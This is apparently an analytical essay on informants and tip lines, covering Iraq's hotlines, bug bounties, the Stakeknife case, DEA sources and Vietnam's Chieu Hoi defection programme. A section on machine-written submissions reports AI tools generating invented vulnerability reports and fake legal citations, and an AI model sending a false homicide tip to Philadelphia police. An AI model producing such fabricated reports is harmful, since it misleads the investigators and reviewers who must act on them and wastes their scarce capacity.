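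The tip studies do not refute Hazelton, because they examine week-to-week changes, while Hazelton is explaining how whole campaigns succeed. A government could gain a few tips through restraint and still win because of a bargain with a warlord. The best reply to Hazelton is probably that such bargains also depend on promises. A warlord who expects the government to arrest him once he disarms has little reason to accept, so even a ruthless government needs to keep some commitments.

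Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya is harder to fit with the model. Russian forces shelled villages more or less at random, and insurgent activity in those villages then fell. Condra and Shapiro found the opposite in Iraq using a similar measure, so defenders of restraint cannot easily dismiss Lyall's result as a product of his method.

Condra and Shapiro accept that indiscriminate violence can work under some conditions. It may frighten people into submission or, on a large enough scale, kill or drive out those who would have supported the insurgents. Neither effect requires anyone to volunteer information. The Iraq studies looked at a handful of accidental deaths at a time, which may anger people without making them feel that resistance is hopeless. Shelling a village could anger people and also make resistance seem hopeless. Fewer attacks from one village might also mean that its fighters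 had left to attack from somewhere else.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gives a general reason to expect random violence to work poorly. People obey a threat if obeying keeps them safe. If shells fall on helpful and unhelpful villagers alike, the villagers gain nothing by helping. Kalyvas argues that an armed group does better to punish only those who work against it, at least where it controls the area. But it needs information from residents to identify those people.

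Coalition troops sometimes tried to get information by force. In the Iraqi village of Dhuluaya, farmers said that soldiers bulldozed their fruit groves because they had not informed on the resistance. An officer reportedly told a local delegation, "you know who is in the resistance and you do not tell us." The account does not record whether anyone then talked. A farmer who did would have faced the same risk of retaliation as before, with a new grievance against the soldiers asking for his help.

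### Tips and victory

The tip studies found that in the weeks after insurgents harmed civilians, government forces received somewhat more information and carried out somewhat more successful operations. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in Afghanistan in 2009, made a much stronger claim than these studies support when he said that civilian casualties could decide whether his side won or lost the war.

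Insurgents could often recover from such losses. An intelligence analyst who worked on Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against militants in northeastern Afghanistan, said the enemy took only two or three weeks to replace each leader the Americans killed. A tip that leads to a capture may save lives that month without changing who controls the valley a year later. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Wright and colleagues conclude that information may help a government win battles, but that winning a war takes a broader strategy.

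Restraint may have helped in Afghanistan even though the war was lost. Critics of the campaign argued that military control was only a small part of creating a legitimate government, and more tips could not supply the rest. The war might also have gone worse under looser rules, though no comparison can settle this because there was only one Afghan war.

It is also unclear whether the benefits of the tips outweighed the drawbacks of the rules. Soldiers who hold their fire to protect bystanders may take more risk, and some may die as a result. To test the fourth step of the cooperation argument, researchers would have to compare those losses with the bombs that tips helped to clear, which neither tip study did. Condra and Shapiro also note that an action that provokes more attacks in the short term could still help to bring about a settlement later.

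Iraq's tip lines helped Coalition forces find bombs, weapons and wanted men, but the improvement in security did not last long after American troops left. By 2014 the Islamic State was advancing through the country, and the government had set up new tip lines for residents of Fallujah and Ramadi.

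## False reports: the Basra hotline and machine-written submissions

The studies of tips in Iraq counted only reports that staff had judged useful. Useful reports were a small minority of calls to the telephone lines, and operators had to find them among threats, pranks and lies. None of the five steps of the cooperation argument covers this sorting, although an authority gains little from willing informants if it cannot pick out their reports.

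### The Basra line

British forces ran a regional branch of Iraq's 130 hotline for Basra and three other southern provinces. Iraqi police officers answered the calls and, sometimes with British advisers and linguists, classed them as tips, malicious calls, nuisance calls, errors or other. In *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence*, Shaver (2016) analysed the daily counts for June 2006 to February 2007 and for January and February 2009.

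In the earlier period the line received about four tips a day, roughly 1% of all calls. On some days about 1,200 false calls came in for every five tips. The worst day was October 10, 2006, with 2,122 false calls and nine tips. Shaver attributes the false calls mainly to insurgents trying to tie up the line, but the counts do not show who was calling, and they include simple errors. In one week of July 2007, 1,702 of 4,774 callers hung up, some of whom may have been residents who lost their nerve.

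The national line in Baghdad had the same problem. According to a 2007 American military document, it received about 5,000 calls a day, and three out of four were harassment or death threats. Shaver and Shapiro cite a press report that women also called to offer the operators sex, or just to chat. Five or six police officers staffed 15 phone lines around the clock. They slept on the floor under their desks because insurgents had made it dangerous to travel to work.

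### Delay and misdirection

According to Shaver, false reports can delay or crowd out true ones, and they can send soldiers to the wrong place or into an ambush.

The national line was so crowded that operators answered only about 1,000 of its 5,000 daily calls. From these they wrote about 120 reports with some intelligence value. If the 4,000 unanswered calls contained the same mix, the line missed about 480 more such reports each day. The real loss may have been smaller, since a determined caller would ring again, but a warning about a roadside bomb can be worthless an hour later. Most of the 120 reports led to no response, so answering more calls would have helped only if someone had been free to act on the extra reports.

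Misdirection is more dangerous and harder to detect. Nouman Shubbar, an adviser to the Iraqi police, told Shaver about a raid on a suspected safe house in Baghdad. Gunmen attacked the convoy as it left and wounded three officers. Shubbar first called this an ambush, then said it could have been a coincidence. An army could in theory lose more to planted tips than it gained from real ones without realising it, but Shaver found only one reported case of bait. A tip led police to a booby-trapped body near a Baghdad coffee shop, and the explosion injured two of them.

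### Bombs and weapons caches

To test whether the real tips helped despite the many other calls, Shaver compared daily changes in tips with changes in attacks and discoveries over the following two weeks. Operators classified each call when it came in, before anyone knew what it would lead to. If staff had reclassified calls later and counted only the successful ones as tips, the data would have linked tips to success automatically.

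After tips rose, troops found more roadside bombs and weapons caches. About a week later, bomb, mortar and rocket attacks fell. Overall violence did not clearly change, and shootings rose at first. Shaver suggests that soldiers came under fire while raiding places that callers had named. Planted tips could also explain the shootings, but a combined count of ambushes, assassinations and fake bombs did not rise after tips did.

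This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Shaver's full model estimates more than 80 coefficients, plus one for each week, from only 310 days of data, so chance patterns could easily appear in the results. As in Afghanistan, heavier patrolling could also have both brought in more calls and uncovered more bombs. British and American forces could act on a good tip almost anywhere at short notice, so a poorer government might gain less from the same calls.

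### How much a filter can do

Whether real tips survive a flood depends on the filter, meaning the people, rules or software that decide which reports to pursue. The share of real reports among those that pass is:

share = k × T / (k × T + e × F)

There are *T* true reports and *F* false ones. The filter keeps a share *k* of the true reports and a share *e* of the false ones.

On a bad day in Basra, *T* was 5 and *F* was 1,200, so only 0.4% of the calls were real. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of true reports and rejects 99% of false ones. On average it passes 4.5 true reports and 12 false ones, so 27% of the reports it passes are true. The table shows how this share changes as false reports become more numerous or more convincing, assuming the filter still keeps 90% of true reports.

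| False reports | Share of false reports rejected | False reports passed | True reports passed | Real share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 99% | 12 | 4.5 | 27% |
| 12,000 | 99% | 120 | 4.5 | 3.6% |
| 1,200 | 95% | 60 | 4.5 | 7% |
| 12,000 | 99.9% | 12 | 4.5 | 27% |

With ten times as many false calls, soldiers would have to check about 28 reports to find a real one, instead of about four, even though the same number of residents would be helping them. To bring the share of real reports back to 27%, the filter would have to reject 99.9% of false calls.

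False reports weaken the fifth step of the cooperation argument, which concerns whether a rival can get equal help. Insurgents who receive no tips can still hide the real tips their enemy receives among false ones, and this takes far fewer people than winning over a province.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a filter works. A filter that rejected every call on that day in Basra would have been right 99.6% of the time and found no tips.

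### Reports of software flaws

Machine-written text takes little effort to produce, and it can greatly increase the number of reports and make false ones more convincing. Some of the best records of its effects come from bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws in software. Like tip lines, they rely on voluntary cooperation from strangers.

curl, a free tool for transferring data, runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, and other blog posts, has described what happened to its bounty. From 2019 the programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had proved real, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, as people sent in AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. The team therefore had to examine at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from six or seven.

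Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to make things up. Rewards had reached as much as $10,000, according to the Linux news site LWN. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports. Stenberg does not know why curl was different.

Within months the problem had changed. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that false AI reports had been "practically gone" since spring. The share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities rose back to about 15%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another Stenberg post. But by May reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as in the bounty's nearly seven years.

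True reports can overwhelm a small team too. The curl maintainers were so worn out that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts that the break went well and no emergency came up. That autumn, a report revealed a severe flaw, only the third the team had rated that serious since 2021, and they brought forward a release to fix it. If the reporter had found it in early July, the official channel would have been closed for weeks. Since October 26, the team has handled less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help.

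Other programmes have closed or changed their terms. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, commented on the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). The code-hosting company GitHub still welcomes them, but in *Raising the bar* it tells reporters to check their tools' output and supply a working demonstration of the attack. GitHub no longer pays cash for low-risk findings.

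GitHub's approach looks more sustainable than a ban on machine-written reports. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so a ban would have rejected the reports of real flaws too.

### Complaints to public bodies

Ombudsmen, tribunals and councils have described a similar rise, but much of their machine-written mail seems to come from people with a real grievance. In Britain, an organisation of local-government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest known one is about 200 pages. These figures come from a Guardian investigation, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). A caseworker in one MP's office estimated that about half of the emails it receives involved AI. Britain's information regulator said that AI-written requests for official records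 are often long and repetitive and may contain invented facts, which makes it hard to tell what the person wants.

Counts of complaints have risen as well:

- The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 in 2025, up 54%, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026).
- Australia's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up 23%, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*.
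- The workload of Australia's workplace tribunal grew by 70% in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*.

AI is only one cause of these increases, and nobody has measured its share. The European Ombudsman's office says part of its increase came from AI tools recommending the office to people who needed help. Those people may have had valid complaints that they would not otherwise have filed anywhere. The British coverage included the record number of information requests received by London's transport authority, but that number was only 5% above the previous peak.

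A genuine complaint can also contain false claims. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that, according to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, AI-written complaints often cite invented laws and rulings and increasingly cause delays. A customer whose bank mishandled a payment may send a letter full of invented cases. Staff cannot discard it, so they have to separate the real grievance from the invented citations, which takes longer than spotting a prank call.

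### Filtering by AI

Some institutions are responding with AI of their own. Wiltshire Council in England has considered using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies. Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received 130% more submissions in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The company's AI agents now process close to half of them, closing clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. If the submitter comments on a report the agents closed, a person reviews it. In October the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

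Lee, a HackerOne vice-president, writes that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler cases, but does not say how many real flaws the agents reject. When real reports are rare, that is the most important figure. The right to a human review helps only if the reporter is still paying attention and cares enough to object.

AI systems also still struggle to tell security flaws from ordinary bugs. In November 2026 a scanner run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. Although 41 of the 45 reports pointed to real problems, a filter that classified reports the same way would have wrongly passed 40 of them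 as vulnerabilities.

There is less evidence so far from police tip lines, but Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped an AI model's false tip before it reached Philadelphia detectives.

### Identity and anonymity

Since the summer of 2026, HackerOne has required people to verify their identity before they submit reports to a paid programme, which makes it harder to keep sending worthless ones under new names. A researcher who wants to be paid has little reason to object, but a Basra resident who reported a neighbour's bomb workshop could be killed if her name got out. An identity check on the hotline would have kept away many pranksters and probably most of the informants.

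Tips about people are also harder to check than reports about software. A reviewer can test a reported flaw on a spare computer, but soldiers may have to drive to a house to learn whether it contains weapons.

The national line in Baghdad partly addressed this problem by asking callers whether they would accept a call back. If a caller agreed and the report looked promising, British contractors, former officers from Northern Ireland, arranged a meeting. If they judged the caller useful after two or three meetings, they handed the new source over to American-led intelligence or special operations units. The handlers could then recognise the source's reports without searching through thousands of calls, but the source had to give up the anonymity that had made calling safer.

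## Why informants talk: pay, pressure and conviction in Northern Ireland and the United States

The Baghdad callers who agreed to meet a contractor were on their way to becoming informants. An informant needs lasting access to a group, which few outsiders have. Sir Iain Livingstone, a former head of Scotland's police, told British MPs that people who live virtuous lives know very little about terrorism or organised crime (Northern Ireland Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Police and armies therefore recruit many informants from the people they are trying to catch. If those people mostly want money or a shorter sentence, an authority's legitimacy may matter little to them, and a gang with enough cash could compete for their help.

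### Three motives

Some informants talk for pay. One American airline employee received more than $600,000 in under four years for helping the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Management and Oversight* (2016).

Others talk under pressure, usually the prospect of prison. Salvatore Gravano, second in command of New York's Gambino crime family, was awaiting trial with his boss, John Gotti, when he agreed in 1991 to testify against him. Gravano admitted taking part in 19 murders, and a judge sentenced him to five years.

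A third motive is conviction: the informant has come to believe his group is doing wrong. Sean O'Callaghan killed for the Provisional IRA, the main armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland during the Troubles (late 1960s to 1998). By his own account, the killing came to disgust him, and from 1979 he informed on the IRA to the Irish Republic's police without seeking payment. He later gave himself up and went to prison for two murders.

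Real motives are often less tidy. Wright and colleagues quote research by Dudai and Hearty (2022), who found that people in the Troubles informed out of spite, desperation, ideology, self-gain or self-preservation. They also quote Kirk-Smith and Dingley (2009), who write that some members of both republican and loyalist groups informed "not for money or revenge" but because they realised that what their organisations were doing was wrong. (Republicans wanted a united Ireland, and loyalists fought to keep Northern Ireland British.)

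This kind of conviction is different from believing that the authority is legitimate. A man could decide that the IRA was murdering people for nothing and still think the British had no right to govern any part of Ireland. O'Callaghan took his information to Irish police, not British ones. Legitimacy may still influence which agency a willing informant approaches. Boutcher (2024) reports in *Operation Kenova Northern Ireland ‘Stakeknife’ Legacy Investigation* that the British Army thought many of its sources would never have dealt with the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), Northern Ireland's police force, because they saw it as biased against Catholics. The Army had an interest in believing this, since many RUC officers saw no need for the Army to run its own informants.

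### How the Army ran Stakeknife

Operation Kenova was a police investigation into an Army agent inside the IRA, codenamed Stakeknife. Jon Boutcher, an English police chief, led it from 2016, and Livingstone completed it in December 2025. The British government has refused to name the agent. BBC News identifies him as Freddie Scappaticci, a west Belfast man who denied it and died in 2023.

The Stakeknife case is unusually well documented and shows how an authority recruits, manages and pays an informant over many years. Army handlers recruited Stakeknife in the late 1970s. O'Neill, in *MI5 closely involved in handling of IRA spy Stakeknife, says report*, quotes the Kenova investigation's finding that his motive seemed to be either fear of prosecution or "a desire for financial gain". After nine years and about £40 million, investigators still could not say which it was.

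After recruitment, handlers met him every seven or eight days on average. A special unit known as the Rat Hole processed his information and staffed a dedicated phone line for him day and night. Kenova recovered 3,517 intelligence reports attributed to him. The Army paid him sums ranging from about an average annual wage to tens of thousands of pounds, and helped him buy a property. Handlers also flattered him. According to the Police Service of Northern Ireland, which replaced the RUC, they assured him that the whole intelligence world would miss his reports if he gave up.

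The Irish Times' *Protecting Stakeknife seemed to outweigh protecting life of a victim* (2025) describes how, by the 1990s, Stakeknife was complaining about his treatment and the strain of so many years as an agent. The Army wanted him to continue and kept flattering him. In the mid-2000s, years after he had stopped reporting, officials resettled him in Great Britain with a detached house and a car.

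Using an informant's information can expose him. If police raid a house that only four people knew about, the group will suspect those four. In the late 1980s the Army temporarily stopped giving Stakeknife's intelligence to the RUC because it suspected the police had used some of it to identify a suspect in an officer's murder. Boutcher argues that an agent in an active terrorist group can seldom help prevent more than a handful of attacks before the group becomes suspicious.

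### Lives saved and lost

Stakeknife, an Army informant, belonged to the IRA's Internal Security Unit, which vetted recruits, investigated failed operations, and tortured and killed people it suspected of informing. People in the Force Research Unit, the Army unit that ran him, claimed that he had saved hundreds of lives. Boutcher found that they had calculated such totals partly by estimating how many people a recovered bomb or gun could have killed and counting them all as lives the agent had saved. But the IRA might never have used the weapon, or soldiers might have found it anyway.

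Kenova reviewed about 90% of Stakeknife's written reports. Boutcher estimated that the information had saved the lives of identifiable people numbering in the high single or low double figures. If it saved ten, that is one life for about every 350 reports. The reports also had other uses, and the records seldom show what anyone did with them.

Boutcher also thought that keeping Stakeknife in place had probably led to more deaths than it prevented. Operation Kenova's *Final Report* describes prosecution files that implicate him in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. The IRA might have killed the same people without his help, so those murders cannot simply be attributed to the decision to run him as an informant. The stronger evidence against his handlers is that they could have prevented some deaths. Investigators found that "time and again" the security forces failed to act on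 his reports, apparently because they put protecting him ahead of saving the victims.

Boutcher made his estimate before MI5, Britain's domestic security service, found further files covering almost all of Stakeknife's career. The balance is therefore uncertain, but little evidence supports the claim that hundreds of lives were saved.

### When handlers left the law

Handlers in Northern Ireland had almost no workable rules. Under a 1969 Home Office circular, police informants could play only minor parts in crimes that others had planned. The circular did not apply to the RUC, the Army or MI5, and officials accepted that it was unsuitable for terrorist groups, where membership itself was a crime. The RUC, MI5 and several official inquiries asked for proper guidelines, but governments resisted through the 1980s, and Parliament did not legislate until 2000.

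Some handlers promised agents who admitted to crimes that they would never stand trial or go to jail. Boutcher points out that the handlers had no power to grant immunity, so the promises were unlawful. Stakeknife's handlers twice flew him out of Northern Ireland on military aircraft for a holiday when they knew the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder and false imprisonment. The Army also discussed how he could hide his assets from future legal claims.

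Handlers probably could not have kept to the law and still kept Stakeknife in place. Gavin Robinson, a Northern Irish MP, argued to Livingstone that if a man whose job was to kill informers stopped killing, his colleagues would want to know why. Livingstone agreed that every well-placed source is close to crime, but said that handlers should have stopped using this one when his conduct reached torture and murder. They would have lost his intelligence but, if Boutcher's estimate is right, they would probably also have saved lives. Following the rules would then have been worth more than the information lost, though this is only one case, and a notorious one.

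The damage continued long after the Troubles. Boutcher discusses another Army agent, Brian Nelson, who worked inside the loyalist Ulster Defence Association (UDA). A 2012 government review by Sir Desmond de Silva found that Nelson's handlers knew about murders and attempted murders he was committing. It also found collusion in the UDA's 1989 murder of Pat Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, and Prime Minister David Cameron apologised to the family. A public inquiry is examining how far the state protected or directed the killers, according to The Irish Times' *Pat Finucane inquiry to examine extent to which killers ‘protected or directed’* (2026). Kenova sent files on Stakeknife and others to prosecutors, who charged no former IRA members or security force personnel.

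Livingstone told MPs that the refusal to name Stakeknife remains a major obstacle to public support for state agencies in Northern Ireland. A committee of MPs has also called on the government to name him (The Irish Times, *UK government should formally name Stakeknife, Westminster committee urges*, 2026). Successive governments have relied on a policy of neither confirming nor denying who was an agent, partly because they fear that people will refuse to inform if the state might later expose them. Boutcher answers that other agents died to protect Stakeknife, so agencies that say they must protect informants failed to do so. Both arguments predict how potential informants would react, and the public cannot check either prediction because recruitment is secret.

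Secrecy can also weaken court supervision of agents. In July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office published *Agent X Investigation*, a report on false evidence that the High Court and a specialist tribunal had received about a different agent.

### What the DEA pays for

The DEA had over 18,000 active sources in its American offices between October 2010 and September 2015, and it paid about half of them a total of roughly $237 million. NBC Los Angeles put the average at nearly $25,000 for each of 9,540 paid sources, but the agency's Intelligence Division paid about $25 million to nine people, and one source collected over $30 million in 30 years. DEA officials had earlier told auditors from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that they could not enforce the drug laws effectively without confidential sources (*The Drug Enforcement Administration's Payments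 to Confidential Sources*, 2005).

The later auditors could not tell how reliable the sources were because the DEA generally kept tips only if they led to an arrest or seizure. Suppose one source sends 20 tips and another sends 500, and five from each lead to arrests. The two would look equally reliable in the files, though agents acting on the second source's tips might have questioned hundreds of innocent travellers.

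The DEA did not always stop paying sources it knew had lied. It took back one source who had given false testimony in trials and depositions. Thirteen field offices used this person over about five years and paid $469,158, including more than $61,000 after the agency had deactivated the source a second time for lying to a prosecutor. The auditors estimated that the agency may have paid $9.4 million to more than 800 sources after deactivating them.

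The DEA least closely supervised the people it called "tipsters", who were supposed to volunteer information without direction. It paid 477 of them an estimated $26.8 million, or about $56,000 each, more than twice the average for all paid sources. Many worked for airlines, railways, bus companies or parcel firms. But agents told them what to look for, and some agents asked for entire passenger lists almost daily. Some parcel workers handed over customers' packages, and one earned more than $1 million in five years.

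In these cases the DEA paid employees to pass on information their employers held. It gave at least 33 employees of Amtrak, the national passenger railway, more than $1.5 million over five years. In 2014, Amtrak's inspector general found that one employee had sold the DEA passenger information that the railway's police would have provided free.

### Leniency and false testimony

Leniency is often more valuable to an informant than money. US federal law sets minimum sentences for many drug crimes. A judge can go below the minimum to reward a defendant for helping to investigate or prosecute someone else, but only if the prosecutor asks. Police can also offer leniency earlier and less formally, for example by not reporting an offence to prosecutors.

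In *Snitching* (2009), law professor Alexandra Natapoff describes these exchanges as a large and mostly secret market in guilt. People with serious criminal connections have the most information to trade, so they can get better deals than minor offenders who know nothing. Police may overlook new crimes by an informant who is still useful. Most defendants plead guilty, so a lawyer may never question the informant in court. Natapoff also argues that heavy use of informants damages trust in the poor, often Black neighbourhoods where police recruit most of them. If so, police who pursue informants could lose some of the ordinary tips and crime reports they rely on.

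Informants with a reason to lie have helped to convict innocent people. *The Snitch System*, published in 2004 by Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, examined the cases of 111 people exonerated from death row since the 1970s. Informants or other witnesses with incentives to lie had contributed to 51 of the convictions, or 46%, a larger share than mistaken eyewitnesses or false confessions. In 2015 the National Registry of Exonerations, using a broader sample and a narrower definition, found a much lower share. Jailhouse informants, who claim that a fellow prisoner confessed to them, had testified in about 8% of all its cases.

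The two figures show that offers of leniency can produce convincing lies as well as information, but neither is an error rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many informants told the truth in cases where the defendant was guilty, and exonerations include no such cases.

### Comparing the motives

Direct evidence on informants' motives is thin. J. Mitchell Miller's *Becoming an Informant* (2011) draws on interviews with dozens of former drug informants in the American South, some of whom had been working off criminal charges while others wanted money or revenge. For *Snitching and the Code of the Street* (2003), Rosenfeld, Jacobs and Wright interviewed active offenders in St. Louis. Most denied being informants but thought that others often informed. Dabney and Tewksbury (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Power*, relied on police officers, who see what an informant asks for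 but may not know why he came forward. Such studies can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, since they are unlikely to include informants who are dead or still active. They also don't test which informants gave more accurate information.

With those limits, pay and pressure both seem to make information less reliable. A paid source has a reason to keep producing stories, and a defendant needs a story big enough to interest a prosecutor. Someone acting from conviction has less reason to invent things, though he may exaggerate the crimes of a group he has come to hate. He may also flatter himself about his motives, and O'Callaghan's motives are known mainly from his own account.

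Pressure probably gives police the best access, because they can choose whom to investigate, and a senior member such as Gravano has a great deal to tell and a long sentence to avoid. Agencies can recruit airline clerks with money more easily than crime bosses, who may already be rich. They can't produce conviction, so they have to wait for someone like O'Callaghan to make contact.

Paid relationships can last the longest, as the DEA's 30-year source suggests. A defendant has less reason to help after sentencing, unless police find new charges. Informants who act out of conviction may keep helping for years, but they remain in danger throughout, and even they can become exhausted.

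Pay, leniency and conviction burden the public in different ways. Taxpayers can see payments to informants if someone records them. The harm from leniency is harder to see because it falls on the victims of people who serve less time or go on to commit further crimes. Gravano, for example, left witness protection and by 2000 was under arrest in Arizona over an ecstasy ring. Informants who act out of conviction burden the public least, although an authority may still have to decide what to do about crimes they committed before they changed their minds.

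### What a gang can match

Criminal groups can buy information. In 2023 a New York jury convicted Genaro García Luna, who had been in charge of Mexico's federal police, of taking bribes from the Sinaloa drug cartel. An Irish judge, Peter Smithwick, also concluded in 2013 that someone in an Irish police station had passed information to the IRA before it killed two senior RUC officers in 1989. Neither group needed the state to see it as legitimate in order to recruit state officials.

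Fear is less useful for getting accurate information. The Internal Security Unit tortured suspects into confessing, and Boutcher says nobody should trust those confessions. Some of its victims had never been informants, and members had accused them because of power struggles, disputes over criminal schemes or extramarital affairs. Fear did not stop people from informing either. Boutcher told MPs that the IRA resorted to killing suspected informants because the security forces had been so successful at recruiting agents. That success also weakens the case for legitimacy, since many of those agents came from communities where the British state had little of it.

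IRA interrogators also promised some suspects that the mistreatment would stop if they confessed, then usually killed those who did. The suspects had nobody to appeal to. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Santobello v. New York* (1971) that when a prosecutor's promise helps persuade a defendant to plead guilty, the state must keep it or the court must provide a remedy. Since 2005, Britain has allowed written agreements that give offenders immunity or a lower sentence in return for help. A gang can bribe a judge, but it cannot lawfully cancel a prison term, and no court will enforce its promises.

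These protections are much weaker for informants who have nothing in writing or whose work is secret. In *Wade v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that judges can review a prosecutor's refusal to request a lower sentence only on narrow grounds, such as racial bias. Since *Totten v. United States* (1876), American courts have refused to hear a spy's claim that the government broke a secret agreement. These informants have to rely on the agency's reputation, as they would have to rely on a gang's.

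Witness protection is another advantage governments have. The US Marshals Service has protected more than 19,000 witnesses and relatives since 1971, and says that nobody who followed its rules has been killed while under its active protection. A gang can hide someone in a safe house, but it cannot issue a genuine new identity or call on police across the country. Witnesses do not always want protection, however. Angela Dawson's family in Baltimore turned down a move, and people who enter the federal programme may have to give up their home, job and most of their friends.

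Potential informants in west Belfast in the 1980s could see the bodies that the IRA left in public to deter others, but they could not have known the handlers' instructions. Boutcher found no case in which prosecutors had charged anyone over the murder of a suspected informer.

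## Amnesty and leniency: Vietnam, Nigeria and price-fixing cartels

Besides recruiting informants inside a group, a government can invite members to leave it openly, through a defection programme.

Many members of an armed group stay because leaving looks more dangerous. A guerrilla who is ill, hungry and afraid of air raids may still expect his comrades to kill him if they catch him leaving, and soldiers to shoot him if he gets away. The government can do little about his comrades, but it can promise that soldiers will not harm him. If he believes the promise, leaving may become the safer choice. The offer also affects fighters who never accept it, because each has to wonder whether the man beside him will soon lead soldiers back to the camp.

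A guerrilla offered amnesty has to surrender before he can find out whether the government will keep its promise. A suspect considering a plea deal faces the same risk, but he at least has a lawyer and a named prosecutor. A defection programme makes its offer to thousands of strangers, who will judge it largely by what happened to the first defectors. A law-bound government should convince them more easily than a gang could, because courts, legislators or newspapers can hold it to its word.

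### Open Arms in Vietnam

In April 1963 President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam called on the Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas fighting his government, to defect. The programme was called Chieu Hoi, usually translated as "Open Arms". British and American advisers had pressed for it after similar efforts in Malaya and the Philippines. Koch (1973), who helped develop the programme, wrote its history, *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, for the research institute RAND.

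Diem made defectors a cautious offer: those with families could go home, the government would help those without means, and lawbreakers could earn clemency through "meritorious patriotic acts". In 1967 the government went further and promised amnesty, full political rights and help finding suitable work. The amnesty did not cover major crimes committed before a person joined the Viet Cong.

A defector could surrender with or without one of the safe-conduct passes that aircraft dropped over the country. At a reception centre, interrogators checked his story and asked about units and hidden weapons. He then attended political lectures and could learn a trade. After 45 to 60 days he left with a small allowance and a six-month exemption from the draft.

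More than 194,000 people had accepted the amnesty by the end of 1971. The peak year was 1969, when 47,023 did so. Nearly all held low ranks. Of the roughly 145,000 who accepted it between 1967 and 1971, only 1,108 were North Vietnamese soldiers.

Few Viet Cong defectors changed sides out of conviction. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) drew on interviews and on the personnel cards of more than a thousand defectors. According to Koch's summary of the results, people left because of military pressure, hardship, fear of death and homesickness, and many still approved of some Viet Cong aims and expected the Viet Cong to win. They had to believe that the government would not kill them, but they did not have to see it as legitimate.

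The Viet Cong took the programme seriously. They made defection punishable by death and burned the leaflets. Near Can Tho in late 1968 they killed the entire family of a defector who had guided allied troops. In 1971 one of their regional headquarters complained that its troops could hardly tell friends from foes, which is the kind of distrust that should arise when soldiers believe the offer.

Defections also fell when the government looked weak. About 1,700 people defected in May 1963 but fewer than 100 in November, when a coup overthrew Diem. People have little reason to trust a promise of amnesty from a government that may soon fall. But Carrier and Thomson found that many defectors knew or cared little about politics in Saigon, and the Viet Cong's military successes that year may explain as much of the drop as the government's weakness does.

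### False defectors, cost and intelligence

The figure of 194,000 is too high as a count of guerrillas. In 1964 American advisers thought that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 defectors were genuine. Rewards for bringing in defectors made the count less accurate. Officials in two provinces began in 1967 to pay anyone who persuaded a guerrilla to defect, and the scheme went nationwide in late 1968. The rates ran from 3,000 piastres for an ordinary guerrilla to 250,000 for a regional commander. Three-quarters of the defectors in the first half of 1969 supposedly had such a sponsor, but some sponsors were officials who had done nothing, and staff at the reception centres offered to split the money with new arrivals. This makes the total for 1969, the highest of any year, one of the least reliable. The government ended the payments that summer.

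Officials counted some people twice. The Viet Cong might force a defector back into service after he went home, and he might then escape and register again. Until 1970 officials had no working system for following people after they left the centres, so they could not tell how often this happened.

Defectors could also be spies. Intensive checks in 1968 and 1969 found little infiltration. But in the spring of 1971 guerrillas overran 31 militia outposts, up from nine in the same period of 1970, and there were signs that false defectors had helped them from inside.

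Koch puts the cost per defector at $14 in the early years and $350 by 1969. The later figure seems low, since the whole 1969 budget of $28.5 million comes to about $600 per defector. Even that was cheap compared with fighting. Koch reports an estimate that eliminating 1967's military defectors in battle would have led to more than 3,000 allied deaths. The estimate is probably too high, because reluctant recruits were the most likely to defect, and they might have fought badly or deserted anyway.

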